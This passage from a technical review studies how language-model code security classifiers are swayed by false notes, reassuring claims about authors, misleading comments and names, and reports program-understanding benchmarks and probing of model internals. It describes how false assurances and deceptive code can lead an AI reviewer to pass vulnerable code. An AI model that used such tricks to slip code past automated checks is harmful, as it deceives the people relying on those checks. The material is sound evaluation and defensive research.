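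The case for bias is stronger when the claim concerns the author, because the researchers attached each reputation to both vulnerable and safe code. Shahriar and colleagues argue that a model using the claim sensibly would inspect suspicious code more closely, find nothing wrong in the safe functions, and so raise no extra false alarms. Their argument rules out better inspection as the cause of extra false alarms, but a model that had learned, perhaps correctly, that inexperienced authors write more flawed code would also raise them.

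The researchers also examined nine flaws that GPT-5.2 detected only when the request credited an expert. Its explanation was right for two, partly right for two and wrong for five, so most of these extra detections were not real discoveries. But the model gave each explanation after its verdict and in no more than ten words, so the explanations are weak evidence of how it reached the verdicts.

A threshold shift can make a classifier much worse at separating vulnerable programs from safe ones, even when it leaves discrimination unchanged in each condition. Because authors choose the words that accompany their own code, the reassuring claim could appear only on vulnerable programs. In the invented example, recall would then be 0.46 and the false positive rate 0.40, so $d'$ over the whole collection would fall from 0.51 to 0.15.

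People respond to an author's status too. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The engineers rated code from junior authors slightly lower for quality, readability and security. The AI label made no detectable difference. The seniority label did not affect how many comments the engineers left, so it may have changed their general impression more than their search for faults. The engineers rated the code rather than classifying it as safe or vulnerable, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with the models'.

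### True and false notes from an analysis tool

A model can read the code to check a claim that the function tests an index before using it, but not a claim about the author's reputation. Liu and Gao studied claims of the first kind, using a static analyser they had built for C and C++. For each risky operation, such as reading from an array, the analyser lists the conditions that hold whenever the program reaches that operation, and anything the function fails to guarantee.

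The models reviewed the same functions under six conditions:

| Notes given to the model | Functions |
|---|---|
| None | Vulnerable and repaired |
| All true notes | Vulnerable and repaired |
| True notes about the operations that the repair affected | Vulnerable and repaired |
| True notes about other operations | Vulnerable and repaired |
| False assurance that a missing check exists | Vulnerable only |
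| False alarm that an existing check is missing or inadequate | Repaired only |

The study used 916 PrimeVul pairs and eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies, for a total of 16,572 reviews. Not every model went through every condition. Unlike Shahriar's models, these wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The main comparisons were between false and true notes about the same operations, so the model always had notes to read and only their truth varied.

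Giving two DeepSeek configurations all of Liu and Gao's true notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which was not significant. These notes described the code without identifying the vulnerability, whereas Thornton's larger gain came from tools that had already confirmed every flaw.

False assurances considerably reduced detection. The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of 83 vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. In a later replication on seven other models, detection fell significantly for four, by 13 to 19 points. It fell only slightly for models that already flagged almost everything.

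False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration, and sometimes they raised it. The share of repaired functions that deepseek-chat correctly cleared rose from 67% with true notes to 79% with false alarms. This may be because it disputed the false note in 80% of its written answers to alarms, compared with only 28% of its answers to assurances. The models typically responded to an alarm by going to the operation, finding the check and rejecting the note, whereas they more often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on.

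### Why a threshold change does not fit

If notes only moved the threshold, an alarming note should have the opposite effect of a reassuring one. In the invented example, an alarming note as strong as the reassuring claim would lower the threshold by 0.36 standard deviations and raise the false positive rate from 0.40 to 0.54. When given alarming notes, however, the models in Liu and Gao's study tended to produce fewer false positives, clearing more of the repaired functions.

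Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards the claim it made, compared with true notes. They wrote down their prediction before running the seven new models. False assurances moved those models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The average difference between the two effects was 16 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24).

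According to Liu and Gao, a pure threshold change would make this difference zero. That is only approximately true, because the same shift changes more verdicts when more scores lie near the threshold, and the two kinds of note accompanied different functions. The direction of the alarm effect is better evidence, since a lower threshold can't reduce the number of functions flagged. But the false alarms appeared only with repaired functions, so the rates alone don't rule out that alarms made the models more lenient about all code. The written answers make that unlikely, because in them the models cite the check described as missing in the alarm.

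This is consistent with the Claude results, where an earlier verdict of "vulnerable" raised false positives by 20 points. A bare verdict gives the model nothing specific to look up, and Shahriar's format left little room for looking things up. The two studies also used mostly different models, so nobody knows how much each difference matters.

### Missed flaws despite correct reading

A preliminary experiment had suggested that deepseek-chat rarely misreads the structure of code. The model predicted the outputs of 135 Python programs step by step, and Liu and Gao extracted 1,257 factual claims from its reasoning. None of the 337 about program structure was wrong. The few errors were in values specific to a run, such as the length of a string or the number of times a loop repeated.

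Zero errors in 337 claims is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%. The programs were also easy, with at least 98% of the final predictions correct, so the result may not extend to long C functions. When the same model reviewed 30 PrimeVul pairs, its statements about individual lines were almost always right, but it judged only 10 pairs correctly. Adding the analyser's facts raised this to 11, but presenting them as a checklist reduced it to 5 or 6. The model tended to declare a function safe once it had worked through the list.

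Liu and Gao then asked deepseek-chat to check each note, and it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could therefore refute most false assurances, but it often didn't check them during a normal review. Assurances may be somewhat harder to refute completely. In 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model rejected every false alarm for 48 of the repaired functions, but every false assurance for only 36 of the vulnerable ones. This may be because a single line can show that a check exists, while showing that it is absent may require reading the whole function.

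### Instructions and separate checks

Changing the instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Presenting assurances as claims to verify initially raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82%. Liu and Gao had picked this wording as the best of four on the same functions, so they repeated the test on new ones, where detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not significant. Printing the source line that contradicted a false note had no effect. Removing all assurances lowered recall by 10 points when the notes were true and relevant.

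A separate check worked better. In one request, the model compares each note with the code and quotes the deciding line. The second request lists the confirmed notes and, separately, the notes that the code contradicts, and the model gives its verdict. On 300 new pairs, with the prediction fixed beforehand, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. Detection and clearance with true notes were unchanged overall. In earlier tests, silently dropping the contradicted notes had helped only about half as much as listing them.

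A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, while its detection rate with true notes fell by 5 points. Neither change was significant. The method doubles the number of requests and relies on the same model to check the notes and judge the code. Liu and Gao also wrote every false assurance so that the function itself contradicted it. A real analyser can be wrong about code elsewhere in the program, and checking one function would not catch that error.

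## Tests of whether models can follow what a program does

A model may change its verdict because it can't work out what the code does and has little else to rely on, or because it can work this out but doesn't do so while classifying. Liu and Gao's preliminary test pointed to the second cause, since deepseek-chat described individual lines almost perfectly but misjudged most pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions.

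A model that can't follow the code has to be replaced or paired with a tool that runs the program, but a model that can follow it and doesn't may only need to reason before it answers.

To separate the causes, researchers leave safety out of the question and test understanding in three ways:

- *Equivalence.* The model decides whether two programs behave alike on every input.
- *Output prediction.* The model works out what a program returns for one input.
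- *Stated rules.* The model receives rules for running programs and has to apply them, even where they differ from the usual ones.

Passing one of these tests shows that a model can follow what a program does, at least for programs of the size tested. A failure is harder to interpret, because the same model may pass when it answers in another format.

### Equivalent programs that look different

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. Earlier collections mostly used small edits, such as turning `a < b` into `b > a`. The researchers used compilers, other program-rewriting tools and contest submissions to get harder pairs.

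| Category | How the equivalent programs differ | Average lines | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | One lacks some dead code | 541 | 47.9% | 68.8% |
| CUDA (for graphics chips) | Different arrangement of loops and memory | 437 | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| x86-64 (processor instructions) | Different instructions with the same result | 14 | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Python, algorithms | Different solutions to one contest problem | 82 | 67.3% | 84.2% |
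| Python, names | Different variable names | 70 | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Python, both | Different solutions and names | 35 | 67.0% | 83.2% |

For the C pairs, a tool sorted pieces of randomly generated programs into dead and live code. Deleting a dead piece gave an equivalent pair, and deleting a live piece gave a non-equivalent one. In one example, the dead code would run only if two separate variables had the same memory address, which never happens, but a reader has to reason about memory to see this.

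The CUDA pairs came from a compiler that can produce many versions of one calculation, and the non-equivalent ones combined different calculations. For the x86-64 pairs, a program called a superoptimiser searched for better instructions. In one case it replaced a loop that counted the 1s in a binary number with a single instruction. The pair counted as equivalent if the superoptimiser could prove that both versions gave the same result, and as non-equivalent if a test showed a difference. In Python, an accepted contest solution paired with a rejected one gave a non-equivalent pair. (These labels are less certain, because a contest's tests can miss a bug.)

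The paper's first version reports scores for 17 models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 78.0% overall. The average was 62.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. The version published in November 2025 has different figures.

The models did best when only the names differed. They did much worse when equivalent programs looked different, and most of their errors were judging equivalent programs to be different. On the CUDA pairs, o1-mini recognised 99.0% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 2.5% of the equivalent ones (5 of 200). The figures for o3-mini were 90.5% and 27.5%. Li, Wei and colleagues attribute this to the extensive restructuring, which makes equivalent programs look substantially different. The high scores on non-equivalent pairs are weak evidence of understanding, because a model that answers "different" whenever the text looks different would also get them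 right.

In *QuantumSemEval*, Mondal tested thirteen models on 260 pairs of programs for quantum computers. The models reliably spotted the non-equivalent pairs but were much worse at recognising the equivalent ones. In *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2025) found that the models they tested were barely better than older methods that match text.

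On the C pairs, many models did worse than random guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38.5% on 400 pairs, which is too low to be bad luck, so it probably relied on a misleading feature of the text.

Even a correct answer may not show that a model followed the code. After o3-mini correctly judged one CUDA pair equivalent, the researchers made two faulty versions, each missing a line that makes parallel parts of the program wait for each other. Without this line, one part can read data before another has written it. The model still called both versions equivalent to the original. After a hint about the missing lines, it correctly explained both faults. This is only one example, but it suggests that the model could identify the fault but had not checked for it.

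Asking models to reason step by step did not help much. GPT-4o's score fell from 65.0% to 62.5%, and o1-mini's rose by less than half a point. But the three best models all reason at length by default before answering. Brief written reasoning may not be enough for programs hundreds of lines long.

### Nine small changes to short programs

On short programs, step-by-step reasoning can make a large difference. Saghatchian and colleagues started with 418 Python functions from a collection of introductory exercises. They applied between one and five changes to each, from this list of nine:

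| Change | Example | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Swap plus with minus, and times with divide | `a + b` → `a - b` | altered |
| Flip the first `True` (or `False`, if there is no `True`) | `return True` → `return False` | altered |
| Swap "and" with "or" | `a and b` → `a or b` | altered |
| Reverse each comparison | `x > y` → `x < y` | altered |
| Rename the most frequent variable | `total` → `VAR_0` | preserved |
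| Insert an unused assignment | a new variable that nothing reads | preserved |
| Insert a block that never runs | an `if` whose condition is always false | preserved |
| Swap the two sides of a comparison | `a > b` → `b < a` | preserved |
| Rewrite a loop | `for` → `while` | preserved |

Each non-equivalent pair contained exactly one change that altered behaviour, so a non-equivalent pair with five changes had four that did not. The researchers drew 4,500 pairs for testing from the full set of 67,658, with 450 equivalent and 450 non-equivalent pairs for each number of changes.

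Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, judged 88.0% of the pairs correctly with direct answers and 99.6% with step-by-step answers. The gap grew with the number of changes, and after five changes the scores were 79.3% and 99.3%. The programs were the same in both conditions, so the model was able to judge most of the pairs that it got wrong when it answered directly.

This matters for safety classifiers because many of them, including most fine-tuned detectors, answer directly.

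GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest of the five models, called nearly every pair different, partly because the prompt contained one worked example with the answer "no". Without the example, it recognised 31% of the equivalent pairs instead of 12%, but still answered "different" far too often.

### Finding the change that mattered

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether a model can identify why two programs differ. In a second task, Saghatchian and colleagues told the models that exactly one change had altered the program's behaviour and asked them to pick it from the list of nine.

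| Model | Equivalent or not: one change | Equivalent or not: five changes | Which change mattered: one change | Which change mattered: five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, direct | 98.3% | 79.3% | 93.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, step by step | 100.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.2% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.9% | 91.9% | 94.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 60.7% | 70.9% | 3.3% |
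| GPT-4.1-nano | 58.0% | 53.7% | 87.8% | 44.2% |

(The last four models also answered step by step. Their prompts included a worked example, and the two for Qwen did not.)

With five changes, Qwen's direct answers were right 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four altering changes. Mistral-Small-24B usually detected that two programs differed, but after five changes it identified the cause only about a third of the time.

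Llama 3.1 8B did far worse than random guessing after five changes because it often blamed changes that preserve behaviour, such as the renaming or the block that never runs. Lu and colleagues found a similar error when models explained flaws and mistook an incidental feature for the cause.

GPT-4.1-nano did better on this task than its equivalence score would suggest. Across all pairs, it identified 61% of the changes that altered behavior, compared with Mistral's 54%. It did poorly on the yes-or-no equivalence question because it also answered "different" for equivalent programs.

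In a third task, the models had to list all the changes in the order the researchers made them. GPT-OSS-120B, the best, got 39.3% right overall, but no model got more than 1.1% right on programs with five changes. These scores understate what the models understood. The tool that inserts the block that never runs also creates a variable name from a number computed from the program at that point. Two different orders can therefore produce programs that are identical except for this name. The prompt didn't explain the naming rule, so even a reader who understood the program perfectly would have had to guess the order.

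The other two tasks don't have this flaw, but all the programs are short. Judging by the EquiBench scores, a model that can compare two ten-line functions may be unable to follow a 500-line file.

### Predicting output without familiar names

To predict a program's output, a model has to trace only one run, whereas an equivalence test covers every possible input. The names in the program should not affect the prediction.

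Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested whether models can follow what a program does. Like Casalnuovo and colleagues, they separated a structural channel in code from a naming channel. If models follow the structure, removing the names should make it harder for them to explain a program's purpose but should not affect their predictions of its output.

GPT-4o's summaries of whole classes (groups of related functions) were worse when the original names were removed, scoring 58.7 out of 100 instead of 87.3. In one example, it identified a Minesweeper game from the original code, but described the renamed version line by line without mentioning a game. Summaries of contest programs changed much less, probably because those programs already had short, uninformative names. GPT-4o also graded the summaries, which makes the exact scores less reliable. Still, failing to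 identify a program's purpose is a serious problem for a scanner that has to decide whether a package is malicious.

The second part was not. Accuracy at predicting output fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval, a set of Python classes, and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems. The paper doesn't state which models or new names these two comparisons cover, but it also gives separate results for four models and four ways of renaming. Averaging over the models gives:

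| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Neutral placeholders, such as `var1` | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Strings of characters that look alike | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Names that suggest the wrong behaviour | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Le and colleagues kept only the more complex programs, which left small samples of 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. They ran each program five times, but that doesn't make up for having so few programs. Each ClassEval program accounts for 2.7 points, so most of the differences in that column amount to one or two programs.

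Le and colleagues argue that names help models to recall code and its output, both memorised in training. To test this, they gave each program new inputs that should produce a different result, and counted how often the models repeated the old result. On the contest programs, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with lookalike names and twice with misleading ones. Llama 4 Maverick did so 9, 5 and 3 times. This is good evidence that familiar names sometimes trigger recall, which means that accuracy on well-known programs can overstate a model's ability to trace code.

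But recall doesn't explain the whole loss. DeepSeek V3 never repeated an old output on the contest programs, yet its accuracy on them fell from 99.3% to 91.8% with lookalike names. On ClassEval, where it repeated only two old outputs, its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 69.3%.

The models may also have lost points because they confused one variable with another. All four kinds of new names remove the familiar ones, so all four should disrupt recall. But lookalike names, which people would find hard to tell apart, lowered scores by far the most. Neutral placeholders are a fairer test of what happens when meaning disappears, and they lowered scores by 4 points on one set and 7 on the other.

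### False text inside the program

In CodeCrash, Lam and colleagues tested renaming, false comments and other changes on many more programs. They used 800 short functions written by a language model, and 479 questions about 85 contest solutions written by people. The table shows how many points 17 models lost on average when they predicted outputs directly. The figures are from the paper's first version.

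| Change | Functions written by a model | Solutions written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Conditions rewritten in a roundabout way | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Useless code inserted | 8.0 | 3.9 |
| All three together | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| False descriptions in comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| False descriptions in print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| False hints about the result | 7.1 | 17.8 |

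Neutral names lowered scores only slightly on the model-written functions, which were all already called `f`. Scores on the human solutions, which had informative function names, fell by 8.2 points when those names were replaced. This supports the finding by Le and colleagues on a larger sample.

False descriptions did about as much damage in print statements as in comments, so the models were evidently responding to what the text said rather than to its format. Deleting comments would therefore not be enough to protect a classifier from false descriptions. A tool can't simply delete print statements too, because they run and add to what the program displays, even though they leave a function's return value unchanged.

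The effect of each kind of false text varied widely between models. On the human solutions, false descriptions in comments lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 7 points, while false hints lowered it by 32. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the drops were 34 points with false descriptions and 13 with false hints. A developer who tests a classifier with only one kind of false text could therefore miss its main weakness.

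Answering step by step cut the average loss across the main changes from 23.2% of the original accuracy to 13.8%, and it also helped with false comments alone. Models built to reason at length were more robust, but they used two to three times as many tokens when a false hint contradicted the code. In extreme cases one of them, QwQ-32B, wrote more than 12,000 unnecessary tokens as it went back and forth between the hint and the code. A classifier with an output limit might reach it before giving a verdict.

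These losses mostly come from models failing to use an ability they have. The models predicted the same outputs correctly without the false text, which didn't change the calculation. But the recall experiment makes this less certain, because some of the original correct answers may have come from memory.

### Operators that change their meaning

A third kind of test prevents a model from relying on what it already knows about programming. In the benchmark that Thimmaiah and colleagues built, the prompt includes a complete set of rules for running programs in a small version of C, written as an operational semantics. The researchers then changed the rules in two ways:

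- *Swapped operators.* Familiar symbols exchange meanings, so that `+` subtracts and `<` means "greater than".
- *Unfamiliar symbols.* Characters from a rare script, Caucasian Albanian, replace the usual operators and keywords but do the same jobs.

The researchers first checked that models could read the notation. A model had to match an English description to one of five rules, or a rule to one of five descriptions. Most models were nearly perfect, so difficulty with the notation can't explain most of the later errors.

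The models then predicted the final value of every variable in 162 programs that the researchers had adapted by hand. The variables had random names that gave no clue to their purpose, and a typical program was 19 lines long.

| Model | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
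| QwQ-32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B Qwen version) | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 77% | 2% | 48% |

In their summary, Thimmaiah and colleagues report accuracy of up to 90% under ordinary rules, with drops of as much as 40 to 60 points when operators change meaning or programs become more complex. The table shows that the best models were almost perfect under ordinary rules, and that swapping operators changed accuracy by anywhere from one point to more than 90.

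A model that ignored the new rules in the prompt and gave every operator its usual meaning would get nearly every program wrong. The lowest scores, 2% to 7%, therefore suggest that those models kept using the usual meanings.

QwQ-32B could follow the new meanings, but whether it did depended on how the rules were written. When the researchers rewrote the rules in K, a second notation that uses fewer and broader rules, the model got 71% of the programs right after the swap, compared with 7% in the first notation.

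Longer programs were difficult even under ordinary rules. On randomly generated programs, typically 794 lines long, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69% right with ordinary operators and 39% with swapped ones. GPT-5-mini got 55% and 17%.

In the hardest task, models had to write out the whole run, with every rule and every intermediate value. Only four models got any programs completely right, and the best score was 35%. A single mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so a model can score low even if it gets most steps right. A typical run of the short programs had 20 steps, and a model that got each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 36% of such runs without an error.

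### Are unusual rules a fair test?

Tests that swap C's operators, so that `+` means subtraction, may measure a skill that code reviewers don't need. `+` has its usual meaning in almost any program, so a model that struggles with the swap may still follow ordinary code very well. QwQ-32B, for example, scored 98% under ordinary rules.

Thimmaiah and colleagues reply that programmers do redefine operators. Many languages allow it, including Python, C++ and Swift. In Python, a slash divides numbers, but the standard library also uses it to join folder names into a path. A reviewer who always reads it as division will misunderstand code that handles files.

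A broader reply is that every function a programmer writes is a kind of local rule, because only its body determines what it does. A function called `sort` might reverse a list, so a reader has to go by the body rather than the name. In C, `+` is guaranteed to add two integers, but nothing guarantees that a function's name is accurate. A model that can't set aside the usual meaning of a symbol when the prompt redefines it may have the same trouble with a misnamed function. This is an inference from operators to names, which the experiment didn't test.

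With the unfamiliar symbols, a model must apply the stated rules, but those rules don't conflict with anything it has learned. QwQ-32B scored 86% with these symbols and 7% with the swapped operators, so its main difficulty was suppressing what it had already learned. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues found the same difficulty outside programming, in a setting where written rules can change the laws of physics, so that lava may be safe to touch. Larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones when they had to set aside what they had learned.

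Whether the test is fair therefore depends on the code under review. In honest code, names and symbols usually mean what they appear to mean, so a model can rely on their ordinary meanings. Deceptive code is written to exploit that reliance, which makes swapped operators a relevant, if exaggerated, test for a classifier of untrusted code. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 98% shows that a language model can pass this test on short programs.

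## Evidence from inside the models

With open models, researchers can also look for signs of understanding in the numbers that a model computes on the way to its verdict.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token. Inside a layer, *attention heads* carry information from one token to another, and *neurons* transform the information at each token. The hidden states after the last layer determine the model's next word.

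### Probing, attribution and ablation

*Probing* tests whether hidden states contain information about a property. A researcher runs programs with known labels through the model, records the hidden states at one layer, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from them. The researcher then tests the probe on programs it has not seen. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the hidden state $h$ by a fixed weight, then add up the results and a constant $b$ to get the score $w \cdot h + b$. A more powerful probe might learn to compute the property on its own. To check for this, researchers train a second probe on random labels. If the second probe scores nearly as well, the first probe's score is weak evidence about the model.

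A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's hidden states, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe might detect from the hidden states for the database function that the name goes straight into the SQL command, while the model still bases its verdict on the reassuring comment.

*Attribution* scores how much each part of the input contributed to one verdict. Integrated gradients, a common method, starts from a blank input $x'$ and moves gradually to the real input $x$. Along the way it measures how sensitive the output $f$ is to each input number:

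$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Some attribution methods give each part of the input a score, and the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and a blank one. Other methods use attention scores, or pass the output back through the network one layer at a time. Attribution can suggest that a verdict depended on a comment, but different methods can give different answers, and none of them shows what the model did with the comment.

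In *ablation*, the researcher changes the model itself by replacing the output of a head, a neuron or a whole layer with zero or with its average over many programs, then runs the model again. If the verdict changes, the component mattered to it. But removing something that many computations pass through would also change the verdict, so the researcher needs to compare the result with that of removing random components of the same size.

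### From syntax to program states

*Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) used linear probes on small models such as CodeBERT and CodeT5, and found that their hidden states contained a lot of information about grammar and names. With the larger CodeT5, a probe predicted whether a variable had been declared where the code used it, with an error rate of 1.4%.

The probe had more difficulty detecting what code does. In one task, it had to distinguish 550 accepted solutions to a single contest problem from 384 rejected ones. Its error rate with the same model was 23%, close to that of a classifier that only counted which tokens appeared. Because the task used only one problem, it is weak evidence about equivalence in general. Troshin and Chirkova also found that a model's hidden states lost more information about the code when they fine-tuned it for a classification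 task, such as predicting defects, than when they fine-tuned it to translate or write code. This finding is more directly relevant to vulnerability detectors.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, found stronger evidence in a much simpler setting. They trained a model on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Each program came with five examples of the grid before and after it ran, but the training text never included the states in between. The model learned to write correct programs for 92.4% of new examples. They then used probes to try to predict the robot's position and direction, and whether it faced an obstacle, from the model's hidden states as it wrote each instruction.

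The model's hidden states might have encoded only the list of instructions, with the probes computing the robot's state from it. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the instructions different meanings, recalculated the robot's states, and trained new probes on the same hidden states. If the hidden states encoded only the list, probes should learn either set of meanings equally well.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five instructions reassigned |
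|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All the probes were most accurate with the real meanings of the instructions, so the model had represented something about what the instructions do. The strongest probe lost the least accuracy when those meanings were replaced, which suggests that it computed more of the answer itself.

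The evidence that the model encodes future states is weaker. The strongest probe predicted the state two instructions ahead with 77.3% accuracy, but assuming that the robot's state would not change was 75.6% accurate. One instruction ahead, that assumption was more accurate than the probe. The comparison is demanding, though, because the assumption starts from perfect knowledge of the present state. The evidence is also limited to programs without loops or branches.

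More recent work extends this approach to real software. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded hidden states while two models worked through 1,231 programming tasks. Linear probes on these states predicted whether the current code would pass its tests with an AUROC of up to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The probes could also predict the outcome of edits up to about 25 steps ahead. Probes trained on shuffled labels dropped to 0.5, so the signal was in the hidden states. But this check doesn't rule out that the signal came from a test report the agent had just read, or from how easy the task was, rather than from analysis of the code.

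### Types and roles under misleading names

If hidden states track behaviour, a probe should still work after the names change. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) tested this in *TypeProbe* for types, the kinds of value a variable can hold, such as a whole number or a list of strings. They generated matching Java and Python programs with random names, trained linear probes to pick the type of a function's argument from eight options, and then tested the probes on programs whose names stated the wrong type.

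When names in Python code without type declarations were misleading, the probes' accuracy at identifying types fell from roughly 96% to 73% for CodeLlama and from 97% to 88% for SantaCoder, a smaller model. Guessing would give 12.5%, so the probes still recovered much of the type information despite names that contradicted it. The drop may overstate what the models lost, because the probes were trained on programs with neutral names, and a probe trained on misleading names might have recovered more. Gorgone and Carcassi note that their results do not show that the models use this information when they write code.

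In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) probed for a variable's role, such as counting steps or keeping the smallest value so far, which is closer to behaviour. Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered AUROC by at most 1.7 points, to about 0.88. The other names and the comments stayed in place, so the code still contained some clues to the variable's role.

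They also edited programs so that the variable no longer had its role, to test whether the probes' scores would change. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of cases, compared with 75% for a classifier that used only the characters in the code. But the difference was usually too small to change the label, and the probes still labelled 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the role.

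### Ranking two programs and judging one

The same gap appears for vulnerabilities. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, studied eight open models with pairs of C functions, one vulnerable and one repaired. They averaged the hidden states of each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$d = \bar{v} - \bar{s}$$

This gives a direction from safe to vulnerable code. The vulnerable version lay further along that direction in about 83% to 88% of new pairs, depending on the model. However, when a linear probe classified functions one at a time, its best AUROC was only 0.648.

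An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the vulnerable and repaired versions of one function lie at 5.1 and 5.0 along the direction, and those of another function lie at 3.1 and 3.0. Both pairs are in the right order, but an ordinary detector receives only one version of a function, so it needs a threshold rather than a comparison. No threshold separates the vulnerable versions from the repaired ones here, because the functions differ far more from each other than from their own repairs.

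The direction may not represent vulnerability itself. Repairs often add a check, so a direction that tracked the amount of checking code would also order most pairs correctly. The models' hidden states distinguished types of weakness much better, with a median AUROC of 0.877, but recognising what kind of code a function contains can be enough for that task.

Larger models may do better than those Melo and colleagues tested, which had at most 15 billion parameters. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) reports that probes could detect vulnerable code and did so better in larger models.

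### No single direction for correctness

A direction is useful for judging code only if it works on programs unlike those used to find it. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested this for directions that represent code correctness. They tried 576 configurations, varying the prompt, the token positions, the method of calculating the direction, the source of the example programs, the model and the test set. They used each direction to pick the correct program from four candidates, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

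No configuration was best throughout. Subtracting averages, as in the formula above, generally beat the alternative method, but for other choices the better option changed between test sets. With one prompt, averaging the hidden states over the whole response gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, and using the last token alone gave 48% to 54%. On HumanEval, the last token was better.

The researchers suspected that irrelevant differences in style and algorithm between their correct and incorrect programs were blurring the signal. They made new pairs by inserting a single fault into a correct program, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and kept only faulty versions that failed the tests. In another variant, a language model also rewrote the faulty programs without changing how they failed.

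| Programs used to find the direction | New pairs of the same kind | BigCodeBench candidates | HumanEval candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions and independent failed attempts | not tested | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| BigCodeBench solutions with one fault inserted | 83.3% | 19.6% | 29.8% |
| HumanEval solutions with one fault inserted | 71.6% | 22.2% | 47.6% |

Isolating the fault did not help. The direction from BigCodeBench separated new pairs of the same kind well but did worse than guessing on BigCodeBench's own candidates, partly because the two tasks had different best layers. Choosing the layer using BigCodeBench itself raised the score to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%.

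Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different task from judging an independent attempt. An inserted fault can also leave odd-looking code, such as a condition that is always true, and a direction that detects oddness would miss a fluent but wrong solution. Adding the rewritten programs barely changed the results, but this is a weak test of whether style matters, because only faulty programs were rewritten and the rewriting style was therefore itself a sign of a fault.

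### Information that the model can't yet use

Some experiments test directly whether a model can use the information that a probe can read from its hidden states. Vasson and colleagues added directions associated with variable roles to the hidden states while models wrote code. This often changed the roles in the resulting programs but usually made them incorrect. Role changes that left the code passing its tests were not clearly more common than with random directions.

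Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, measured the delay between the two stages. They gave models short Python programs whose output was a single digit. At each layer, they used a probe to try to read the correct digit. They also copied the hidden state into a second prompt that contained the question but not the code, and let the model's remaining layers finish the calculation. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model could use it, a gap of 38% of the model's depth.

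They then compared programs that contained a loop with equivalent ones that wrote out every repetition. The answer became readable at about the same layer in both, but it was less likely to become usable when the repetitions were written out. Writing out the loop, which preserves the program's behaviour, therefore affected a later stage than the one a probe measures.

In some cases, a probe could read the answer from the model's hidden state, but the model never became able to use it. In 22% to 38% of these cases, copying the early hidden state into one of the last few layers made the model give the correct answer. So the model sometimes had the information it needed but failed to process it in time. In the other cases, the probe may have completed a calculation that the model had only begun. The experiment used tiny programs, and a verdict on a long function may depend on many such steps.

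### Do detectors rely on the flawed lines?

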